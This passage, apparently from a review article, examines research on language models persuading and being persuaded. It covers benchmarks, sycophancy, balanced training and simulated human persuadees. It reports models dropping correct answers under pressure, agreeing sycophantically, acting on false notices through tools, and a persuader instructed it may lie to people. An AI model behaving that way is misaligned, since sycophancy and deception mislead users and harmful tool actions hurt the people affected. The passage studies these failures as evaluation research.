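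This matters because the models' opening ratings on opinions clustered at 2 and 4. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest average, 3.41, and Claude 3 Haiku the lowest, 2.94. A model that often opens at 4 needs only one step to count as completely persuaded, so part of the difference in susceptibility between two models may come from their opening ratings. Bozdag and colleagues also published the undivided changes, which give every step the same weight.

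### Rows, columns and the diagonal

Averaging the scores for each pairing gives a table with persuaders in the rows and persuadees in the columns. Here is an invented example for three models.

| Persuader | A as persuadee | B as persuadee | C as persuadee | Effectiveness (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
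| **Susceptibility (column average)** | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.6** | |

Model A moves its three opponents by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so its effectiveness is 0.6. When it is the persuadee, the three persuaders move it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, so its susceptibility is 0.2. Model C, by contrast, persuades badly and is easily persuaded.

If the researchers had tested each model only against a copy of itself, they would have seen only the diagonal of the table, where all three models score 0.4, and would have concluded that the models were alike. But A scores 0.4 because it is good at persuading and hard to persuade, while C does because it is bad at persuading and easy to persuade. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because a single score can't separate a model's ability to persuade from its ability to resist persuasion.

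The averages also depend on which other models are in the table. Replacing C in the last column with a persuadee whose position no model could change would lower A's effectiveness from 0.6 to 0.33, even though A argued just as well. So effectiveness and susceptibility scores can be compared within a table, but not between tables with different models.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, define one ability in terms of the other. Their persuader tries to make a listener accept a false fact, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he actually worked in Munich. The persuader's ability is the share of facts on which the listener ends up giving the false answer, and the listener's ability is whatever remains:

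resistance = 1 − persuasion success rate

In a single pairing, if the persuader succeeds on 30 per cent of the facts, the listener has resisted that persuader on the other 70 per cent. Researchers can treat resistance as a property of the listener only when they average it over several persuaders. Ju and colleagues had the data to do this in their first experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Falcon-3-7B and GPT-4o each argued with all four models. GPT-4o resisted far better than the others, and even the best persuader struggled to get past 50 per cent.

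In that experiment, Falcon did best against listeners that were easily persuaded, including itself, while Qwen did best against GPT-4o and Llama, which were harder to persuade. A persuader's rank can therefore change with the listener, which row averages can hide.

In their next experiment, Ju and colleagues told the persuader to use one of eleven psychological tactics, but each model argued only with itself. Appeals to scarcity raised the success rate in Llama's conversations by 15 per cent compared with plain instructions. Since Llama played both roles, this could mean that it writes good scarcity appeals or that it is easily persuaded by them. Ju and colleagues interpret such differences as weaknesses specific to each model, but they could equally well be differences in how persuasively each model uses a tactic.

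Under this definition, a listener also counts as resistant when the persuader hasn't really tried. In a 2026 version of this task, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64 per cent of its messages instead of defending it. A listener that keeps the right answer after reading a correction had no persuasion to resist, because the message supported that answer.

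### Effectiveness is steadier than susceptibility

When persuaders in *Persuade Me if You Can* made a single argument about an opinion, larger models were generally more persuasive, although GPT-4o mini did about as well. Llama-3.3-70B was the most susceptible persuadee, and GPT-4o was among the more resistant. With up to four arguments, persuaders moved persuadees further, and the persuaders' ranking stayed about the same. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o led, about 30 per cent ahead of Claude 3 Haiku. The persuadees' ranking changed, with GPT-4o becoming more susceptible than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku becoming the most susceptible.

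Persuaders were about as effective with false answers as with opinions, and Llama-3.3-70B was still the most effective. Susceptibility depended much more on the kind of claim. The two GPT models resisted false answers over 50 per cent more than the next most resistant model, even though GPT-4o had been fairly easy to persuade on opinions. Effectiveness and susceptibility are averages over the same pairs of models, so overall effectiveness can hold steady only if other persuadees moved further on false answers while the GPT models moved less. A susceptibility score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the claims were about.

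A later round added four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from 2025. o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the least susceptible persuadee, so a persuasive model isn't necessarily easy to persuade. Bozdag and colleagues present susceptibility as a separate property that existing safety evaluations miss. Their table supports treating it as separate from effectiveness, but showing that safety evaluations miss it would require comparing it with scores from those evaluations.

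Moral dilemmas produce a similar contrast between the roles. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, used 100 scenarios with two possible actions, neither of them clearly right. A model chose an action, a second model argued for the other one over a four-turn conversation, and the first model chose again. The researchers asked about each scenario in six wordings to reduce the influence of phrasing, and measured how much the first model's probability of choosing an action changed. A model that picks an action in 80 per cent of its answers before the conversation and 30 per cent afterwards has changed by 0.5.

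Eight models played both persuader and persuadee, and they differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how persuasive they were. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were harder to persuade. Knowing which model was the persuadee would therefore help more in predicting a conversation's outcome than knowing which was the persuader.

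But the measure ignores direction, so it counts random variation and movement away from the persuader as well as successful persuasion. One comparison suggests random variation was a small part of the total. In scenarios with a clear right answer, Llama-3.1-70B moved Claude 3 Haiku by 0.06, compared with 0.49 in the ambiguous ones. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and a model may vary less at random when the right answer is obvious.

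A model's susceptibility can also differ between factual subjects. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave models up to four persuasive messages against correct yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o mini switched from the right answer to the wrong one on 16 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 57 per cent of medical questions.

Persuadees that change their position mostly do so early in the conversation. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, most persuaders had their greatest influence with their first two arguments. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception on opinions, where its third argument worked better than its second. In the moral dilemmas, extending the conversation from two turns to ten produced only slightly more change. In the 2026 experiments with yes-or-no answers, 82.5 per cent of the changes by Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, came at the first attempt. Part of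 this pattern arises because persuadees that are easy to convince give way at once, so later arguments can affect only those that held out.

The persuadees in these experiments are mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Dementaviciute and colleagues extended the opinion test to models released in 2026, but they used GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee, except in a small check on twenty claims with Claude Haiku 4.5. Their results therefore compare the newer models as persuaders but don't show how easily those models are persuaded.

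### Checking the persuadee's ratings

All these scores assume that a model rates claims consistently. To check this, Bozdag and colleagues first asked each persuadee to rate the same claims five times. Four of the five models' ratings hardly varied, with an average standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.12 points. Llama-3.1-8B was much less consistent, at 0.49.

In the same check, the rating that opened the actual conversation matched the most common of the five repeated ratings only 57 to 75 per cent of the time for the four steady models, and 16 per cent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. The steady models gave nearly the same answer all five times, so they weren't answering at random. Their ratings probably depend on the wording or setting of the question. Their average gap between the two ratings was 0.3 to 0.5 points, and a one-point rise can add anything from 0.25 to 1.0 to the final score.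 This makes comparisons between persuadees more doubtful than comparisons between persuaders, which are unaffected because every persuader faced the same recorded opening.

Bozdag and colleagues then asked 12 graduate students in computer science to read 125 conversations, covering five claims in each of the 25 pairings. The students rated how far the persuadee agreed with the claim, judging from its messages alone. When the researchers sorted the ratings into agree, neutral and disagree, the students' ratings matched the persuadee's 76 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies that about 35 per cent would have matched by chance. On the full scale, the students and the models differed by half a point on average. GPT-4o did the same task on a larger sample of final messages and matched the persuadee's rating in 95 per cent of conversations about opinions and 87 per cent of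 those about false answers.

These comparisons show that a model's rating agrees with what it writes, but not that either is sincere. A model could write that it has changed its mind and give a 5 just to be polite, and the two would still agree.

Multiple-choice questions are a somewhat harder test. In one version, the persuadee was told to judge the claim exactly as stated and chose between five statements ranging from complete support to complete opposition. For opinions, its choice was on the same side as its final rating 92 to 99 per cent of the time. For false answers, GPT-4o mini was consistent in 98 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 92 per cent, but Claude 3 Haiku was consistent in only 72 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B in 69 per cent. Some of the apparent susceptibility of the last two models may therefore come from ratings that don't reflect their position on the claim.

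In the other version, the persuadee answered the original factual question by choosing from the right answer, the false answer that the persuader had defended, and up to two other wrong answers. Depending on the model, the persuadee both reported support for the false answer and chose it in 64 to 78 per cent of cases. These percentages seem to cover only conversations that ended with a rating of 4 or 5, because GPT-4o reached 64 per cent despite its strong resistance to false answers. If so, in 22 to 36 per cent of those conversations the model reported support for the false answer but then chose a different one. The other cases are better evidence of influence than a rating alone, since the model chose the false answer over the right one.

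### When the persuadee converts the persuader

Some of the mismatches arose because the two models had stopped discussing the original claim. In one conversation about watermelon seeds, Llama-3.3-70B ended by completely supporting the statement that watermelons grow in your stomach. It wrote that the statement could be a useful teaching device if the speaker presented it as a humorous exaggeration and then gave the facts. The test recorded this rating of the joke's value as belief in a falsehood.

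The drift can go so far that the roles reverse. In another conversation, Claude 3 Haiku was supposed to persuade Llama-3.3-70B but retreated from its position and adopted Llama's arguments. Llama reported agreement because the two models now agreed with each other, though not with the claim. When the last prompt restated the claim, Llama's rating suddenly dropped. Without that restatement, the test would have counted the conversation as successful persuasion.

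Average agreement also fell at the final decision, for every persuader on false answers and for Claude 3 Haiku on opinions. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to strong persuadees converting weak persuaders. They give the same reason for an unexpected rise in Claude 3 Haiku's effectiveness on false answers. The second explanation looks incomplete, because the score uses the persuadee's final rating, given after the prompt has restated the claim.

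Weak persuaders also struggled in the moral dilemmas. Longer conversations produced slightly more changes of decision for most models, but not for Mistral 7B, the smallest. The transcripts suggest that the models had drifted out of their roles.

### Belief change and sycophancy

Bozdag and colleagues also interpret the fall in ratings at the final decision as sycophancy. On this account, the persuadee goes along with its partner during the conversation and returns to its own view when asked for a decision. Another possible explanation is role reversal, in which the persuadee converts its persuader. In that case the persuadee never accepted the claim, whereas a sycophantic persuadee said that it did. The ratings look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to read the transcript to tell them apart. A final rating that stays high doesn't rule out sycophancy either, because the whole conversation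 is still in the model's context when it decides.

The usual sign that a person has changed their belief is that the new belief outlasts the conversation. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) raises a similar concern that a model may report beliefs that match its partner's but more consistently report different ones in a neutral context.

This standard is hard to apply to a model, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model itself. Starting a new conversation removes the social pressure but also the arguments, so the model will return to its original answer even if the arguments were excellent. Researchers therefore look within the conversation for signs that the agreement goes beyond the last exchange.

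One sign is whether a model keeps its new position after the subject changes. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, asked models for their position on 56 debatable claims, tried to persuade them of the opposite, and asked again. They then added eight unrelated questions and answers to the conversation and asked a third time. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome.

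| Persuadee | Lasting change, no tactic | Lasting change, five tactics | Changed and then reverted, five tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52 | 63 to 69 | 21 to 24 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33 | 42 to 46 | 3 to 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 66 to 81 | below 1 |

About a quarter of GPT-4.1 nano's changes disappeared after the unrelated questions, which suggests that those changes were only temporary agreement. Llama-3.1-8B almost never went back to its original position, but much of its apparent susceptibility may be instability. It changed its position more often in the baseline condition, without any persuasive tactic, than with any of the five tactics, and its ratings were the least steady in *Persuade Me if You Can*.

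Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects a model's later work. Persuasion about an unrelated subject made models spend 56 per cent longer on a web research task than in a baseline condition and visit 16 per cent more websites. But models that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger effects, so a susceptibility score is a poor predictor of a model's later behaviour.

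Another check is to reword the question, since someone who believes that Eugen Roth worked in Paris will say so however the question is put. When Ju and colleagues paraphrased their questions, the success rate fell for all four models. They take this as evidence that the persuaders' tactics were shallow. The drop also suggests that some listeners had picked up a phrase from the conversation without accepting what it stated.

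A researcher can also ask for the model's position outside the exchange with the persuader. In their 2026 experiments with yes-or-no answers, Huang and colleagues asked the persuadee the original question separately, rather than relying on its replies to the persuasive messages. They asked for only yes or no and read the probability that the model gave to each word. They left this check out of the conversation so that the answer couldn't influence what came next. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a similar measurement, in which the model's position is the average of seven answer options, weighted by their probabilities. The model answers after seeing up to ten items from a simulated social media feed, so it is less likely to be simply agreeing with the latest message.

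In those simulations, the persuadees rarely stated the shifts that appeared in their probabilities. A model's self-report can therefore miss a change that has happened, as well as claim one that doesn't last. The probabilities don't measure belief directly either, because the persuasive messages are still in the model's input when it answers.

A better way to separate sycophancy from the effect of the argument's content would be to keep the argument the same and change the pressure. The persuadee could read the argument from a partner who keeps pressing for agreement and, in a separate conversation, as an unsigned text that nobody present supports. Sycophancy would be the likely explanation if the persuadee's position shifted only in the first case, while an equal shift in both would point to the content.

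## The model as persuadee: resisting false arguments and accepting true ones

A low susceptibility score is desirable only if the persuader is wrong. People and other models also argue with a model when it has made a mistake. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on every test of resistance, but nobody could correct it. A useful model rejects arguments for false answers and accepts arguments for true ones, so an experiment has to include both kinds of argument.

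### One hundred questions

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, and a persuader then contradicts every answer. Its arguments against the 70 right answers are misleading, and its arguments for the right answer to the other 30 questions are corrective. The stubborn model gives way to 10 per cent of both kinds of argument, and the gullible model to 90 per cent of both. The discriminating model gives way to 10 per cent of the misleading arguments and 90 per cent of the corrective ones.

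| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Score after misleading arguments only | Score after corrective arguments only | Score after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 7 | 3 | 63 | 73 | 66 |
| Gullible | 63 | 27 | 7 | 97 | 34 |
| Discriminating | 7 | 27 | 63 | 97 | 90 |

With misleading arguments alone, the stubborn and discriminating models both score 63. With corrective arguments alone, the gullible and discriminating models both score 97.

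Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when contradicting a model helps overall. If a is the share of questions the model gets right at first, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Persuasion raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. For the discriminating model this threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent, so it gains from a starting accuracy of 70 per cent. For the other two models the threshold is 50 per cent, so both lose accuracy. The rule assumes that the persuader disagrees with every answer. An expert who mostly challenged wrong answers would improve even the gullible model.

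Real models come close to all three types. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared ten models on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, a user suggested a wrong option if the answer was right, or the right option if it was wrong. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, followed every suggestion. GPT-4o mini abandoned 3.9 per cent of its right answers but accepted only 31.6 per cent of corrections, while GPT-4o abandoned 8.3 per cent and accepted 79.9 per cent. Gemma3-4B fits none of the types, because it abandoned right answers more often (49.9 per cent) than it accepted corrections (35.8 per cent).

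A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that a model weighed the arguments. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they could give those up more readily without considering what the persuader wrote. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) counts a change of answer as compliance if it is equally likely whether the model was sure or unsure of its original answer. The chat versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 showed this pattern when a user disagreed with them. Qwen2.5 changed its answer much less often when it was sure of it.

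### DuET-PD

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test of how models respond to persuasion toward both correct and incorrect answers on two kinds of question. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in fields such as law and health. The safety questions come from SALAD-Bench, where the correct option is the safe one. The 2,246 questions are split equally between training and testing.

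The model first answers a question. If it is right, the persuader argues for a wrong option, usually the one that GPT-4o mini picked as most plausible. If it is wrong, the persuader argues for the right option. The persuader sends three messages. Each one first asserts that the persuader's option is correct and then, except in the simplest version, adds evidence, logic, an endorsement or an emotional appeal. After each message, the model answers the original question again, but this new answer is not added to the conversation.

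The table gives results for three of the nine models after the third message, averaged over all the persuasion techniques. All figures are percentages.

| Model and questions | Right at first | Right answers lost | Right after misleading arguments | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 55.85 | 51.08 | 27.32 | 85.32 |
| GPT-4o mini, knowledge | 43.08 | 71.28 | 12.37 | 96.41 |
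| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 37.38 | 96.65 | 1.25 | 98.74 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85.17 | 12.47 | 74.55 | 26.33 |
| GPT-4o mini, safety | 75.21 | 24.35 | 56.90 | 63.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 72.03 | 94.16 | 4.21 | 71.65 |

Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered 27.32 per cent of all the knowledge questions correctly. It had answered 56 per cent correctly before the persuasion began, so the persuader overturned about half of its right answers. This was still the smallest loss among the nine models.

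On safety questions, GPT-4o changed its answers much less often, keeping most of its right answers but accepting only about a quarter of the corrections. Five of the seven open models did worse, giving up right answers on safety questions more readily than they accepted corrections. Persuasive wording can also make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted more corrections than GPT-4o did, but it accepted falsehoods almost as often as corrections. The gap between the two rates was 2 percentage points for Llama and 34 for GPT-4o, the largest of any model on these questions. Tan and colleagues take Llama's higher acceptance of corrections as evidence of a trade-off in which more capable models become less adaptable, but it looks more like deference than good judgement.

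Better arguments didn't help models tell true claims from false ones. With the two OpenAI models, evidence-based messages outperformed bare repetition by 8.7 points when misleading and by 7.7 points when corrective. With the open models, repetition alone overturned 76 per cent of right answers, and none of the more elaborate techniques did better.

GPT-4o mini seems hard to persuade in the experiment by Nee and colleagues but easily misled on DuET-PD's knowledge questions. Those questions were harder for it. It initially answered 43 per cent of them correctly, compared with 79 per cent in the experiment by Nee and colleagues. DuET-PD's persuader also argued for three turns, and the model could reply at length instead of giving only a letter. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

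### Training on both kinds of argument

Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had already proposed training models in both directions in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at every turn, which produced a branching tree of possible conversations. A reply's score counts the right answers in it and in everything that follows:

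score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies directly below it

A reply that only expresses disagreement can score well if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers compared replies at the same point and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. They used equal numbers of examples in which the model should resist and in which it should give way.

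For comparison, some models were trained on only one kind of example. Before training, Mistral 7B answered correctly in 25 per cent of test cases with misleading persuasion and 66 per cent of those with corrective persuasion. Training it only to resist persuasion changed these figures to 65 and 22 per cent, so it gained about as much in resisting false arguments as it lost in accepting true ones. Balanced training, which used both kinds of example, produced 53 and 59 per cent. Balanced training worked better on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the figures rose from 55 and 62 per cent to 80 and 69 per cent.

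Balanced training also helped Llama-3.1-70B when a user questioned its answer without giving a reason. The original model's accuracy fell from 73 to 40 per cent, while the trained model's stayed at 73. In discussions between the original model and a weaker one, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model answered first, because the weaker model then had the first chance to influence it. Training the stronger model removed most of this difference.

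Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determines when a trained Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer. They could predict whether it would change with 96 per cent accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Adding whether the alternative was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. The model seems to have learned to pick whichever answer it finds more plausible. This works on trivia it partly knows, but would probably work less well on subjects where a falsehood seems more plausible than the truth.

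Tan and colleagues extended this idea to DuET-PD with a method called Holistic DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, making the preferred reply more likely. In Holistic DPO, the preferred replies include refutations of misleading arguments, acceptances of corrective ones, and correct answers given before any persuasion. The researchers compared it with resist-only training and with prompting the model to accept correct information and resist incorrect information. The table's percentages are all for Llama-3.1-8B.

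| Version | Knowledge: right answers lost | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers lost | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 99 | 94 | 72 |
| Cautious prompt | 95 | 99 | 81 | 87 |
| Resist-only training | 7 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic DPO | 74 | 89 | 14 | 70 |

Holistic DPO worked well on safety questions, where accuracy under misleading arguments rose from 4.21 to 76.54 per cent. But on knowledge questions the model still lost nearly three-quarters of its right answers.

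The best version depends on how often the model's first answer is right. If a persuader contradicted every first answer, these results imply that final accuracy on safety questions would be 90 per cent after resist-only training and 84 per cent after Holistic DPO. Resist-only training does better here because it raised the model's initial accuracy to 90 per cent, leaving few mistakes to correct. On knowledge questions, where the model's first answer was right less than 40 per cent of the time, Holistic DPO would do better, reaching 66 per cent compared with 43 per cent for resist-only training. Even the original gullible model would reach 63 per cent on these questions.

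### Source, message and receiver

Huang and colleagues tested only misleading arguments, but they varied more factors than DuET-PD does. They varied the source of an argument by attributing it to a member of the model's own group or to a supervisor, its wording by making it more polite or adding statistics, and the receiver's state by prompting the model to take on traits such as low self-esteem. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether social media posts were hateful.

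The same change could have opposite effects on different models. Low self-esteem lowered the share of its answers that GPT-4o mini kept by an average of 19 percentage points. Presenting the source as a supervisor made Mistral 7B harder to persuade, and on hateful posts it kept 75 per cent of its answers instead of 46. Politeness helped Llama 3.2-3B resist persuasion on general knowledge, where it kept 24 per cent of its answers instead of 4.

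Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, kept only 3.5 per cent of its answers on average in the baseline condition. Because 82.5 per cent of its changes came at the first persuasive turn, little more than a contradiction was enough to change its answers. Among the other models, larger ones did not reliably keep more of their answers. Qwen 2.5-7B kept 49 per cent, while its 72B version, about ten times as large, kept 33 per cent. GPT-4o mini did best with 72 per cent, but the researchers had selected questions that the related GPT-4o answered with high confidence, which may have helped it.

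A source may matter more when it gives the model a reason to believe the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the question and the wrong answer the same but changed who endorsed the answer. Models changed their answers far more often when the endorsement came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. It is generally sensible to give experts more weight, but doing so also gives persuaders a reason to invent an expert.

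Huang and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Repeatedly stating an attitude tends to strengthen it in people, but most of the models became easier to persuade, with resistance falling in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The share of answers that GPT-4o mini kept fell by 19 percentage points on average. Llama 3.2-3B generally became more resistant, as did Mistral 7B on general knowledge and medicine. The researchers suggest that asking for a rating may expose doubts that would otherwise have no effect, but they didn't test this.

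Training the models on examples of their own failures raised the share of answers that GPT-4o mini kept from 60 to 98.6 per cent. A prompt telling it to maintain correct answers raised the share to 95 per cent without any training. But the test didn't include arguments that corrected wrong answers, so neither figure shows whether the model had learned to tell good arguments from bad ones or just to resist all of them.

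### Thinking before answering

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* examined how this affects both the persuader and the persuadee, using seven models from 2024 and 2025, three of which could switch their thinking on and off. The main measure is the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = attempts after which the persuadee gives the persuader's answer / all attempts

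The researchers separately counted how often the persuadee kept its answer and how often it gave some other answer or none. If a persuadee adopts the persuader's answer in 60 of 200 attempts, keeps its own in 120 and gives another answer or none in 20, the persuasion rate is 30 per cent. On factual questions, they counted only cases where the persuadee had started with the right answer, so a lower rate means better resistance to false arguments.

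Thinking made persuadees harder to mislead. It lowered their persuasion rate on factual questions by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was private and 10.4 points when it was shared. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step had a smaller effect.

Persuaders benefited mainly from showing their reasoning to the other model. Thinking in private lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's persuasion rate by 8.7 points and raised Hunyuan-7B's by 1.7. Sharing the reasoning raised persuasion rates on factual questions by an average of 21 points. To find out why, the researchers replaced the shared reasoning with other text.

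| What the persuader added to its argument | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3 |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9 |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

Adding real reasoning raised persuasion success by 19.5 points and adding padding raised it by 16, so most of the gain seems to come from length. Content still mattered, because adding another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made persuasion less successful than adding nothing. Longer messages also helped models persuade people in the Hackenburg experiments, but those messages contained more factual claims.

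In the factual questions, the right answer was always option A and the persuader's was always option D, so a model's preference for one answer position could have affected the rates. When the researchers swapped the two, the rates changed but the pattern across models remained. A larger limitation is that the factual experiments contained no corrective arguments, so they can't show whether thinking also makes a model harder to correct.

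In Lee's experiments, a small open model answered a question, and a user then asked if it was sure, expressing doubt but giving no reason. Lee varied how long a reply the model could write before answering again. When limited to 96 tokens (pieces of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that measured only how often the model kept its right answers would have scored the longer replies as worse.

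These longer replies were separate from the built-in thinking mode, which Lee had switched off. Models built to reason do not always resist pressure better. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way in 18 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13 per cent. The researchers attribute GPT-4.1's lower figure to its already being so inclined to agree that it had little room to become more so. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than switching thinking on and off in the same model.

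### Models released in 2026

All the results so far in this section, including those from papers published in 2026, come from models released between 2023 and 2025. They therefore don't show how well a 2026 model distinguishes misleading arguments from corrective ones on questions with known answers. Two other experiments published in 2026 address parts of this question.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured models' actions rather than their answers. They wrote 196 false notices, on subjects such as payments or changed schedules, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated how credible a notice was. A user then asked the model to act on it with simulated tools, such as one for making payments.

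Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the only one of the five models from 2026, carried out the harmful action for 29 per cent of false notices and the proper action for 89 per cent of legitimate ones. A warning about misinformation cut these rates to 7 and 48 per cent. With a warning, the older Gemma-2-27B's rate of harmful actions fell by a similar amount, from 72 to 52 per cent, but its rate of proper actions fell only from 99 to 92 per cent.

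Rating a notice untrustworthy didn't always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out the harmful action for 27 per cent of the false notices it had rated untrustworthy. Asking for the rating still helped. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, harmful actions were 15 points more common on average across the five models. Huang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they asked for confidence scores. This may be because a credibility rating directs attention to the incoming message, while a confidence score directs it to the model's own uncertainty, but nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

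In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in longer conversations. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting the pressure to the model's replies, and another model grades the transcript. One rule requires the model to keep a well-supported position when the user merely insists, and another requires it to change its position when the user supplies new evidence. For instance, if a user blames a colleague's missed deadline on sabotage, the model shouldn't change its view because the user repeats the accusation, but it should if the user provides a verified admission from the colleague.

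Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, they gave in less, but their replies became cold and dismissive. FIGS probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that an earlier test model had failed. FIGS also relies on another model to grade the conversations, whereas DuET-PD can check each answer against a known solution.

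## The model as a stand-in for a human persuadee

A simulated persuadee costs little, never drops out, and can begin a thousand conversations from the same position. Researchers can also use it for tests that would be unethical to run on people, such as trying to talk someone out of taking a medicine they need. But its changes of mind predict people's only to the extent that it resembles them, and recent comparisons suggest the resemblance is often poor.

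### What has to match

How closely a simulated persuadee must match human responses depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Suppose persuader A moves people by 12 points and persuader B by 8. A simulated persuadee that moves by 24 and 16 points exaggerates both effects but ranks the persuaders correctly. One that moves by 10 points each time matches the average human shift but shows no difference between the persuaders.

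A simulated persuadee has to meet a higher standard when it is used to train a persuader. Training rewards any message that persuades it, including messages unlike any in the original tests, so it has to react as people would to arguments that nobody has written yet.

A model standing in for a human persuadee also has to begin with the positions people would hold before persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a persuasion game in which researchers gave human targets a set of values and expected them to begin with the policy that best suited those values. People finished 366 games, but the researchers had to discard 182 because the target had begun with a different policy. A simulated target that always picked the best policy would have differed from the human target in about half of the games before the persuasion began.

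Earlier experiments checked whether models' self-reports were consistent. Consistent self-reports don't show that a model can stand in for a human persuadee, because a model can report its own position accurately and still react quite differently from a person.

### Asking people after every message

To compare a simulated persuadee with a person step by step, researchers need ratings taken during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues asked both people and simulated persuadees for a rating after every message from the persuader. They call this method PersuasionTrace.

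The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued for a claim if the participant first rated it 50 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100, and against it otherwise. In the standard version, it sent four short messages, and its instructions allowed it to lie. People's views shifted more than a control group's whether they typed, spoke aloud, or discussed a decision of their own, such as leaving a job for a less stressful one. The control group had only nine people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

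The most detailed data come from 84 people who all discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their changes of belief into two groups. One group of 44 people barely moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the persuader's position. The other 40 ended 44 points closer on average. They moved a long way early in the conversation, then moved part of the way back and settled. The average for all 84 works out at about 23 points, which is not typical of either group.

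The algorithm was set to find two groups, so it would have found two even if people had varied smoothly between the extremes. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in total movement and that finer distinctions will need more data. People who began by agreeing strongly with the claim were more likely to move far, perhaps because the persuader was arguing against them and they had more room to move. Answering the same question after every message may also have changed people's answers.

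The researchers also had a model label the persuader's messages for reasoning, emotional appeals, and attempts to build credibility. Credibility appeals were associated with less persuasion, both among 32 people in the standard version and in an older set of 750 debates. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the styles at random.

### A persuadee made of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues built their simulated persuadee around a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked beliefs in which the probability of each belief depends on the beliefs that lead to it. In the network for the social media claim, the belief that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans leads to the belief that short attention spans and misinformation impair a population's thinking, which leads to the claim itself. An argument about attention spans therefore raises agreement with the claim only as much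 as the strength of these links allows.

The network, rather than a language model, keeps track of what the persuadee believes. Each message from the persuader sets off three steps:

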